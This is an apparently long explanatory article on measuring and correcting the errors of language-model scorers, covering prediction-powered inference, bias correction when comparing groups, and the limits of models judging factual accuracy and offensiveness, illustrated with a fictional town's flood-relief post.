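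If the gaps vary more than the human scores, the basic method is worse than ignoring the machine scores. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the machine scores according to how well they track the human ones. A weight of 0 leaves only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. With the best weight and plenty of machine scores, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and machine scores, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) explain in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.9 saves 81%. When they used the method to compare machine translation systems, uncorrected 95% intervals from one language-model scorer contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, while the corrected intervals did so close to 95% of the time.

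*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the correlation between a scorer's flags and the truth. For the threat scorer, with a 1% false-positive rate, the squared correlation is 0.07, so the million machine scores would save only about 7% of the human labels. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, they would save 81%. Lowering the false-positive rate therefore makes each flag more likely to be correct and also greatly reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate the total.

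Weighting doesn't guarantee a better estimate when human labels are scarce, because the same few labels are used both to make the estimate and to decide how much weight to give the machine's scores. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that, for normally distributed data and n human labels, weighting beats human labels alone only if the correlation between machine scores and human labels is above 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.33 with 11 labels and 0.1 with 102. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested the weighted method with a model whose preferences were only weakly correlated with people's, and found it only marginally better than human labels alone.

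Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a scorer judges a model at least as good as itself, correcting the scores can at best halve the number of human labels needed. They found even smaller savings in practice. This limit matters a good deal for companies testing their newest models, but much less for a platform scoring ordinary posts.

### Which texts should people label?

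A random sample of 200 posts has an 82% chance of containing no threats, in which case the platform could not estimate the scorer's sensitivity. Pinterest finds more rule-breaking posts by making each post's chance of selection proportional to its views and to a risk score from its existing safety models. It then weights each chosen post to cancel out its higher or lower chance of selection, so the estimate stays unbiased. Over a year of daily runs, this method raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

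*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) chooses texts for a different purpose, to estimate how well a scorer agrees with people. It draws 20 random samples and measures how well the scorer agrees with other models on each. People then label the sample where that agreement is closest to the scorer's agreement with the same models on the whole collection. This reduced the error in the estimated agreement with people by 18.7% on average compared with an ordinary random sample. Unlike random sampling, the method doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right on average, so it is better for deciding whether a scorer is worth using than for publishing a total.

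A platform that has labelled an unrepresentative set of posts needs to choose its correction carefully. Suppose half of the labelled posts are threats. The threat scorer flags 45.5% of the labelled posts, so its estimate appears to be 4.5 percentage points too low. The basic prediction-powered method would add 4.5 points to the 1.089% flagged in the million posts, giving an estimate of 5.6%, which is 56 times the true share. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.1%, because its correction uses only the error rates. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid when the base rate changes, provided the error rates do not, but a new kind of post could change the error rates too.

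Shen and colleagues use bounds on the error rates instead of fixed values. Their method finds the true share, sensitivity and false-positive rate that make all the human and machine labels most probable, considering only error rates within the bounds. The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments they were ranges estimated from the human labels, each with a 75% probability of containing the real rate. The method had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than methods such as PPI++, and up to about 30% lower when it also handled posts separately according to the scorer's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels.

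If the bounds on an error rate exclude its real value, they introduce a bias that more data won't remove. When the property is rare, this matters most for the false-positive rate. If both rates are fixed at slightly wrong values and the base rate is 0.1%, an error in the false-positive rate shifts the estimated base rate 999 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

### Comparing two groups

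People often want to know which of two chatbots is more accurate, or which of two message boards has more threats. It is tempting to measure the scorer's error rates once and use them for both. The false-positive terms then cancel, and the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes

corrected difference = raw difference / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For a scorer in between, dividing by J makes the difference larger but can't change its sign. If the wrong side is ahead on raw scores, applying the same correction to both sides will therefore widen its lead.

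*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a clear case of this. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each response was correct. The figures below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Method | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
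| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts gave an estimate with the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error much larger but still made the result look certain. Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct sign, but its estimate was three times too large and its interval did not contain the true value.

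Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each group and checking whether the difference could be zero. In the biology test, this check would have clearly shown a difference. In a mathematics test, where the two models were practically tied, the check did not detect a difference in J, but correcting both models with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Passing the check is therefore not enough to justify sharing the error rates, especially when the groups are close. The same problem would arise if a platform compared two neighbourhoods and the scorer more often mistook one neighbourhood's slang for threats.

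### What a report of machine scores should state

Fiedler ends with a checklist for evaluations of AI models, and most of it applies to any use of a scorer. Together with the problems above, it suggests that a report should include:

- the exact criterion and instructions, the version of the model and the threshold;
- whether the results are raw or corrected, and by which method;
- the sensitivity and false-positive rate, with intervals, and how many human-labelled texts they come from;
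- how someone chose those texts, and whether they resemble the texts being scored;
- an interval for the result, and which sources of uncertainty it covers;
- separate error rates for each group in any comparison;
- the precision at the expected base rate, if anyone will act on individual flags.

If the scorer's J is low or differs between the groups, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking whichever method gives the most favourable answer.

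For the million posts, the platform could have people check 500 of the 10,890 flagged posts at random. If they found 41 threats, the platform could report that the flagged posts contain roughly 630 to 1,150 threats, and that about eleven in twelve flags are false. It would also have to say that it doesn't know how many threats the scorer missed. Because the 100 missed threats are spread over 989,110 unflagged posts, people would have to read nearly 10,000 of those posts, on average, to find one.

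## Can a model judge whether a text is accurate?

Scoring a text for accuracy can mean comparing it with a known correct answer, checking it against a supplied source, or judging it without either.

Suppose an auditor has established that a small town received two million in flood relief, and a model has to score a post that says "Two million came in". If the model is given the auditor's finding, it only has to check whether the two statements agree. If it is given the town's accounts instead, it has to find the flood relief payments and add them up. If it is given only the post, it has to rely on its training text, which probably doesn't include the town's finances.

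The tasks usually get harder in that order because the scorer has to provide more of the evidence itself. But a model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France without a source, and a long contract with contradictory clauses can be hard to check even when the model has every page.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models different amounts of help with the same claims. They used more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American organisation that rates political statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". For each rating they calculated an *F1 score*,

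F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity),

and then averaged the six scores. Random guessing would get at most about 0.17. Standard models that saw only the claim and who had made it scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but the two Gemini models with search did worse than without it. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90.

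DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lack access to the right information. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the matching summary was nearly always among those supplied, so the models mostly had to match a claim to a known answer. The experiment doesn't show how well they would judge claims if given the evidence without the verdict. Web search gave models some of the same advantage, since GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The fine rating scale also partly explains the low scores without evidence, because a model can recognise a falsehood and still confuse "False" with "Pants on Fire".

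These models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones are very good at comparing short statements. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 decide whether a sentence expressed a given claim. Two people checked 500 of the sentence-claim pairs. One agreed with the model on 97.4% of them and the other on 95.2%.

### Checking a long text claim by claim

A long text can be accurate in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a single score for the whole is hard to interpret. The usual solution comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, and SAFE, a version with web search that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. Applied to the flood post, it has five steps:

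1. Split the text into single claims. The post contains three: Dunn pocketed the relief money, two million came in, and "my street" has no drains. The scorer drops "Crook", which is an insult rather than a separate claim.
2. Make each claim stand alone. "Two million came in" becomes "The town received two million in flood-relief money." The claim about the drains can't be completed, because nobody knows which street the anonymous author lives on.
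3. Search for evidence on each claim.
4. Give each claim a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".
5. Report the share of claims that are supported.

If the council's minutes record a grant of two million and nobody has audited the spending, one of the post's three claims is supported, so it scores 33%. It would get the same score if an audit had cleared the mayor and the street had good drains. Every claim also has equal weight, as in a yes-or-no checklist, so adding three true and harmless facts about the flood would raise the score to 67% without making the accusation any better supported.

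A stricter rule flags a whole text if any one claim in it fails. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) applies this rule to answers it checks against supplied documents. The rule suits a short accusation better than an encyclopedia article, where one wrong date would get the whole article flagged.

Splitting can introduce errors. If "Dunn may have taken the money" becomes "Dunn took the money", the scorer will check a claim the author never made. In the *Retromorphic Testing* method, the splitting model must therefore keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". The model also doesn't see the source at this stage, so the source can't influence the wording of the claims.

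With clear instructions, such errors can be rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, and another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Splitting too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes cases in which a model did not split a statement with several parts, then approved it on evidence for only some of them. *ElementCheck* checks simple sentences whole and splits only complicated ones.

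### Finding the evidence and using it

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence for 293 claims from three datasets through a fact-checking system built on a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They first gave the system small collections containing little except the relevant evidence. One search retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system was right on only 81%, 74% and 65% of the claims in the three datasets. The 65% is especially poor because always answering "refuted" would have scored 66% on that dataset.

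The system wrongly marked 34 true or false claims "not enough information", although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model declined to decide 15 and gave a verdict on 18, which an automatic check then overruled. One of those 18 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence that contradicted the claim and correctly reasoned that it was refuted, but then wrote "supported" as its verdict. The check found no passage to back that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

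When the same system searched all of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model ask follow-up questions or plan its own searches didn't restore it. So a small model can fail both at finding evidence and at using it, and the two problems have to be fixed separately.

Stronger models also fail to use what they find. *Question's Gambit* (2026) traces 79 wrong answers that GPT-5.5 gave after searching for information. The search failed to return a useful document in only 3.8% of these cases. In 67.1%, it returned one that the model never opened or cited, and in the other 29.1%, the model used one and still got the answer wrong. The model was answering questions rather than checking claims, but both tasks require it to choose which search results to read.

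Human judgments are an imperfect standard for this work. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of those correctly. About four fifths of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed at least roughly a quarter of the errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing AI agents' evidence against the existing labels. When a scorer disagrees with a single expert on difficult material, the expert may well be wrong.

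The search method also makes a large difference. Huang and colleagues' own checker, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE on their claims.

### Failing to catch wrong answers

A model can agree with experts most of the time and still miss most errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was correct, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught under 25% of the incorrect feedback.

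This failure has little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was incorrect. A scorer that approved 96% of the correct feedback and rejected 25% of the incorrect feedback would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything.

The newest models in the study were from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 families, both released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most errors, at 53.5%, but recognised the smallest share of correct feedback, at 83.8%. Jain and colleagues count this against it. But it was better at telling good feedback from bad than a scorer that recognises 96% of correct feedback and catches 25% of errors, with a Youden's J of 0.37 compared with 0.21.

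No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. The strongest of these models do very well on JudgeBench, but there the scorer sees a right answer next to the wrong one. *PremiseCheck* (2026) is a closer test, in which GPT-5.5 looked for factual errors in peer reviews of natural-science papers. The model's AUC was 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and a method designed for the purpose did no better. The figure is rough because there were only 65 errors to find, but it gives little reason to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

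Jain and colleagues tried counting a piece of feedback as incorrect if at least four of the 14 models rejected it. This rule caught only 30.9% of the errors, though that was more than the 19.2% caught by a majority vote, and it still recognised 95.5% of the correct feedback.

They also used human labels for five models' feedback to correct the estimated share of good feedback for a sixth model, much as the Rogan-Gladen formula does. The corrected estimate was off by at most 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. But this method corrects only the overall share, and it assumes that a scorer's error rates are the same for every model's output, an assumption that failed badly in Fiedler's biology test.

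### When governments shape the training text

A model that scores a claim without evidence can only compare it with what it learned from its training text. If a government has censored or written much of that text, the model may treat false claims as common knowledge and true ones as improbable.

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) looked for this by asking seven Western models the same questions in two scripts. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where there is less online censorship, use Traditional ones. Each question was "Tell me about…" followed by one of 582 censored keywords, 500 names of political prisoners or 65 other sensitive subjects. A control set used 491 ordinary nouns. The researchers asked each question ten times. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "tense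 relations" with Han people, but in Traditional characters it described camps and genocide.

Every model showed a significant difference on at least one of four measures, but the measures often disagreed. One measure used a classifier trained to distinguish a censored Chinese encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. When the questions were in Chinese, the classifier found more censored-looking answers in Simplified characters for four of the seven models. One of the four, Llama 3.2, also showed a significant difference on the ordinary nouns, which censorship can't easily explain. The Claude models gave almost no censored-looking answers in Simplified characters but a substantial share in Traditional ones. The study also counted any significant difference in refusals as possible evidence of censorship bias, although the models refused more often in Traditional characters overall. The results show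 that the script can change the answer, but they are weaker evidence that censorship is the reason.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case by comparing a large public collection of training text with news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or distributed. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection, shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of them.

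The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on more of this text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text also moved the answers in that direction, but less strongly. This is the study's best evidence of cause and effect, although the model was small and its original training included little Chinese.

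For commercial models, the researchers had to compare answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which was which, judged GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose the answer to the Chinese version about half the time. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models asked in the local language also tended to be more favourable to governments with less press freedom.

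The models in those tests are now old, but Messing, a co-author, has repeated the main tests on current ones. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries. Newer models also completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media much more often than older ones had. Asking in English does not always help, since DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers were strongly favourable to China in both languages.

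Neither study asked the models to score claims for accuracy. A model that describes a government favourably will probably also be too sceptical of accusations against it, because both outputs depend on the same learned probabilities, but someone would need to test that directly.

State-written text may become harder to avoid as other publishers withdraw. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined pages from state-owned or state-funded news outlets in English web crawls, which companies use for training. Of these pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The recent jump came mainly from editorially independent outlets blocking the crawlers. All state media make up less than 1% of the English pages but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages.

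Developers can filter some of this out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing Russian state propaganda from a model's training data. It also points out that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects. Filtering can't add the articles that the law kept people from writing.

### Do search and supplied sources solve the problem?

Looking things up instead of relying on training helps a scorer when an independent source exists and the scorer can find it, as GPT-4o's gain on the PolitiFact claims suggests. But if the search returns state media, the same influence can affect the score through the evidence.

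Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, gave them passages from Wikipedia or from state media, and measured how often the English answers agreed with Wikipedia about who controls each territory. Wikipedia passages increased agreement in 7 of 8 settings. State media passages reduced it in 8 of 16, made no difference in 6 and increased it in 2.

The comparison favours Wikipedia because Wikipedia supplied both the evidence and the standard for a right answer. The models were also old (the newest was from 2024), and an ordinary search would return a mixture of sources. Even so, the fall in half of the state-media settings shows that retrieved text can make answers worse than no text. Adding the other side's propaganda is not a reliable correction, because combining passages from all the countries in a dispute made answers more consistent between languages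 but also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia.

Supplying a source directly avoids a bad search, but the result then depends on whoever chose the source. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) distinguishes between whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim is correct. If the mayor's office supplies the only accounts, a scorer could correctly report that they contradict the flood post even if the accounts are false.

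### When the right score is "cannot tell"

Some claims have no accurate verdict yet, such as news too recent for anyone to have checked. *CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, reports that a model working alone was right on 78% of claims from before 2023 and 71% of later ones. Search can fill such gaps only after someone has published reliable evidence.

Other claims are contested because people disagree about the standard for judging them. "Crimea is part of Russia" could mean that Russia controls the territory or that it has a legal right to it. A scorer can check who controls Crimea and which governments recognise Russia's claim, but a single accuracy score would hide which meaning the scorer chose.

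Models are poor at recognising when they lack evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a fact-checking competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. In their own tests, the system was less accurate when it searched all of Wikipedia instead of small collections, and the loss was on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information". The small collections had no passage on the subject of 39 of these 65 claims, which made that verdict easy to reach. Wikipedia has something related to almost any claim, and the model may have mistaken a related passage for proof.

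Forcing a system to abstain can also lower its accuracy. The automatic checks that overruled the model's verdicts lowered accuracy by six points on the dataset of real-world claims. A town board would have to test whether its scorer abstains on the right posts, not just count how often it abstains.

The scorer should also be able to answer "cannot tell". On a scale from 1 to 10, a 5 could mean that a claim is half true or that the scorer has no idea. For the flood post, a useful scorer would report that the minutes support the two million, that no evidence yet shows whether Dunn took it, and that the claim about the drains depends on which street the author meant. If the board treated "cannot tell" as "inaccurate", it would remove true accusations posted before the evidence was available.

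## Can a model judge whether a text is offensive?

No evidence could settle whether it is offensive to call Mayor Dunn a crook the way an audit could settle whether he took the flood money. People disagree about what is offensive, partly along demographic lines. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) compared how different people rated the same comments. Black raters found the comments significantly more offensive than every other racial group did, and people over 60 found them more offensive than middle-aged people did. Ratings did not differ significantly by education.

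Raters' judgments also vary with their beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

Adding more raters doesn't remove the disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha (interpreted like kappa) of only 0.24 for a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item. A larger toxicity dataset had an alpha of 0.27.

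### What a majority label discards

Most datasets still give each text a single label, usually the one most raters chose, which doesn't show whether or how the raters disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that raters sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. The raters disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive", so they all objected to the post but differed over how serious it was.

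A majority label can also hide a whole group's reaction. Suppose a fifth of the town board's members are over 60, and the flood post offends 80% of them but only 30% of the younger members. Overall it offends 40%, so the majority label is "not offensive". A model that predicted each group's rating would return both percentages, and the board would have to decide whose reaction counts. If the board uses only the majority label, it follows the larger group's reaction without anyone having decided that it should.

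*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes ways to test whether a model predicts the split among raters. One is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. If 40% of members call the flood post offensive and a model predicts 30%, the distance is 0.1 for "offensive" plus 0.1 for "not offensive", or 0.2. A model that predicts 0% has a distance of 0.8, although an ordinary accuracy test would count it as right because most members did not call the post offensive.

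Predicting each group's rating takes a lot of data. One of the datasets in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) has about four raters per text, so most groups have few or no ratings for any given text. The model has to estimate their reactions from ratings of other texts.

People within a group also disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the groups targeted by the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur to rate 300 posts containing one of these words. Average agreement across the questions was low, with an alpha of 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the b-word. Only 21 people took part, all recruited through AI research networks, so the figures are rough. They still suggest that a group's average rating is a poor guide to what any one member thinks.

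### A fixed definition or written rules

Since people disagree, someone has to choose a definition. Jigsaw, a Google unit, makes that choice for users of its Perspective API, a trained classifier that scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity and related properties. A website can choose the score at which it acts, but it can't change what the score measures. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will end on 31 December 2026 and that it won't help users move to a replacement.

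Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective correctly classified 87.8% of a set of long online comments. It flagged 3.3% of the harmless comments and missed 20.9% of the hateful ones. But the set included only comments that all raters labelled the same way, which excluded the hardest cases. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of texts where the hate is mostly implied, Perspective's accuracy fell to 61.6% and it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts. Half the texts in each set were hateful, so precision (the share of flagged texts that are actually hateful) would be lower on an ordinary website, where hateful texts are rarer.

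With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, each website supplies its own definition of offensive text as a written policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies before it classifies a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version had an F1 score of 82.9% on an older moderation dataset and 79.3% on a set of requests to a chatbot. Perspective was tested on different texts with a different measure, so these scores don't show which of the two is better.

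When OpenAI gave the larger model several policies at once, the model got every label right for 46.3% of the texts, slightly more than the much larger GPT-5 did. The test is strict because one wrong label makes the whole text count as a mistake.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used much longer policies. They gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and asked which rules each conversation broke. The table gives the share of cases in which each model identified exactly the right set of rules.

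| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|
| About 16 separate rules | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| About 29 rules, some with exceptions or conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% |
| About 33 such rules, written in invented terms | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Language models also produced the answer key, and experts checked only a sample of it. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about 15% of the cases with 16 rules would have at least one wrong label. Such errors can't explain the sharp drop in performance on policies with exceptions, though, because the safeguard model found the exact set in 42.3% of those cases, instead of 2.0%, when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already organised. An operator with a long policy should therefore probably run many short checks instead of one long one.

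### A slur, a quotation and the flood post

If a stranger uses a slur to attack someone, both designs will usually flag it. In Chance and colleagues' collection, Perspective gave every post containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40 for attacking a person's identity. A policy-reading model should flag the attack if the policy bans slurs.

Suppose the target of the slur writes, "A man shouted that word at me outside the town hall", but with the slur spelled out. The slur is the same, but the writer is reporting it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes mistaking such reports for abuse as a known source of false positives, which also affects people who quote hateful comments to say they have deleted them. Perspective would probably give the victim's post a high score, since Chance and colleagues found cases where it scored posts highly even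 though raters could tell that the author was quoting hateful language.

A written policy can exempt such quotations in one sentence, but the model may misapply the exemption. Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a quoted or denied statement as if the speaker endorsed it. One exemption in a short policy should be easier to apply than the long policies in their study, but a website would need to test the model on real examples.

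Nobody has published scores for anything quite like the flood post. Perspective would probably score "Crook" the same on every website, whether or not the site tolerates insults to politicians. gpt-oss-safeguard's verdict should depend on the policy it is given. The post would stay up under a rule that allows harsh criticism of officials, but it would come down under a parish newsletter's ban on name-calling. It would also come down under a rule against undermining confidence in the mayor's office, even without the word "Crook".

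### Seven systems, the same sentences

Different systems can also disagree when the rules stay the same. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated 958,500 hateful sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [hateful phrase]", inserting the names of 125 groups into otherwise identical sentences. Some sentences ended with a call to action. Seven systems then scored the sentences from 0 to 1.

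The average score was 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service, 0.569 for GPT-4o and 0.514 for Perspective. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Sentences attacking "woke people", for example, averaged 0.943 with Mistral's service and 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation service.

These gaps somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because the systems use the scale differently. OpenAI's service appeared to flag text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. Fasching and Lelkes also deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so some disagreement was likely.

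The systems' scores differed most clearly on positive sentences containing a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those from OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude's scores seem to reflect the slur and OpenAI's the praise. Scores were much closer on positive sentences without slurs, where five of the seven systems averaged below 0.02.

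The systems in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the template sentences are simpler than real posts. Newer models may agree with each other more. But if a website has to replace Perspective this month, its choice of supplier could change what its users are allowed to say.

### Dialect and reclaimed words

Early classifiers were biased against African American English. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which showed that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. The human labels were part of the problem, because raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Another study that year trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them.

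The bias persists in at least some tools that people can still download. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran toxic-bert, an open classifier, on 10,000 texts in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English texts and 0.15 for the others. Some of that gap could come from differences in topic.

For language models, most of the evidence is indirect:

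- Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. The models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American English than on mainstream English, and often preferred the mainstream version of a text.
- *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six language models all favoured standard English continuations, even after text in African American English.
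- *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which dialect alone led to extra flags for harmful content. It also cites a possible cause, which is that automatic filters remove much of the dialect from training text. In major datasets, as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents contain it.

Mire and colleagues' study and the 2026 study of six models measure preferences, not offensiveness. Their results make it likely that current scorers share some of the old bias, but they don't show how much.

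Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge, because the right reading can depend on who the author is. In a study by Chance and colleagues, Perspective scored posts containing the n-word much as if none of the authors were Black. When raters imagined a Black author, its scores differed by an average of 0.42 from the share of raters who wanted the post reported, compared with 0.14 when they imagined an author who wasn't Black.

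Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether eight language-model systems could tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones in the same 300 posts. The systems' agreement with the majority of raters, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Nearly all the systems did worse than chance on the n-word.

But the kappas are hard to interpret because the raters barely agreed with one another. On whether the n-word was reclaimed in a given post, their alpha was −0.025, so the majority label was close to arbitrary and even an excellent scorer couldn't have matched it reliably. Both the raters and the systems agreed best on the b-word. WildGuard's result is a clear failure, but the other low scores may reflect unreliable labels as much as weak models.

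Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. This improved the F1 scores of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered those of Llama 3 and another open model. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after they added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. But it then gave lower scores to derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. The new line mostly made it more lenient, so a website that made the same change could miss more real attacks.

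### Sarcasm and languages other than English

"Wonderful work on the drains, Mayor Dunn" contains no offensive word, and only someone who knows that the street flooded would recognise it as an insult. Hartmann and colleagues count sarcasm as a form of implicit hate, along with stereotypes and metaphors. All five services they tested had trouble with implicit hate, but their figures don't separate sarcasm from the other forms. People misread sarcasm too, and Chance and colleagues cite a study in which raters from different countries disagreed substantially about hate speech, partly because they interpreted sarcasm differently.

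Implied hate is especially hard to detect in languages that the systems handle poorly. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds online safety tools, tested five open systems in eleven languages. They used implied hate and harmless texts that resemble hate, such as posts that quote a hateful remark to oppose it. The table gives some results for Qwen3Guard 8B, a model for detecting unsafe text. In the last column, people's accuracy is the average of their accuracy on hateful texts and their accuracy on harmless texts. This average can be compared directly with AUC.

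| Language | Harmless texts flagged | Implicit hate missed | Model's AUC | Native speakers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The model produced the fewest false positives in Hindi because it flagged little Hindi text, whether hateful or harmless. It could hardly tell the two apart, so the few false positives don't show that it served Hindi speakers well.

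A larger model didn't solve this. Average AUC across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 with the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8B version, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and didn't rise in Hindi. These models are much smaller than the strongest commercial ones, and their developers built them to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. A platform would have to test a stronger model on Arabic posts before relying on it for them.

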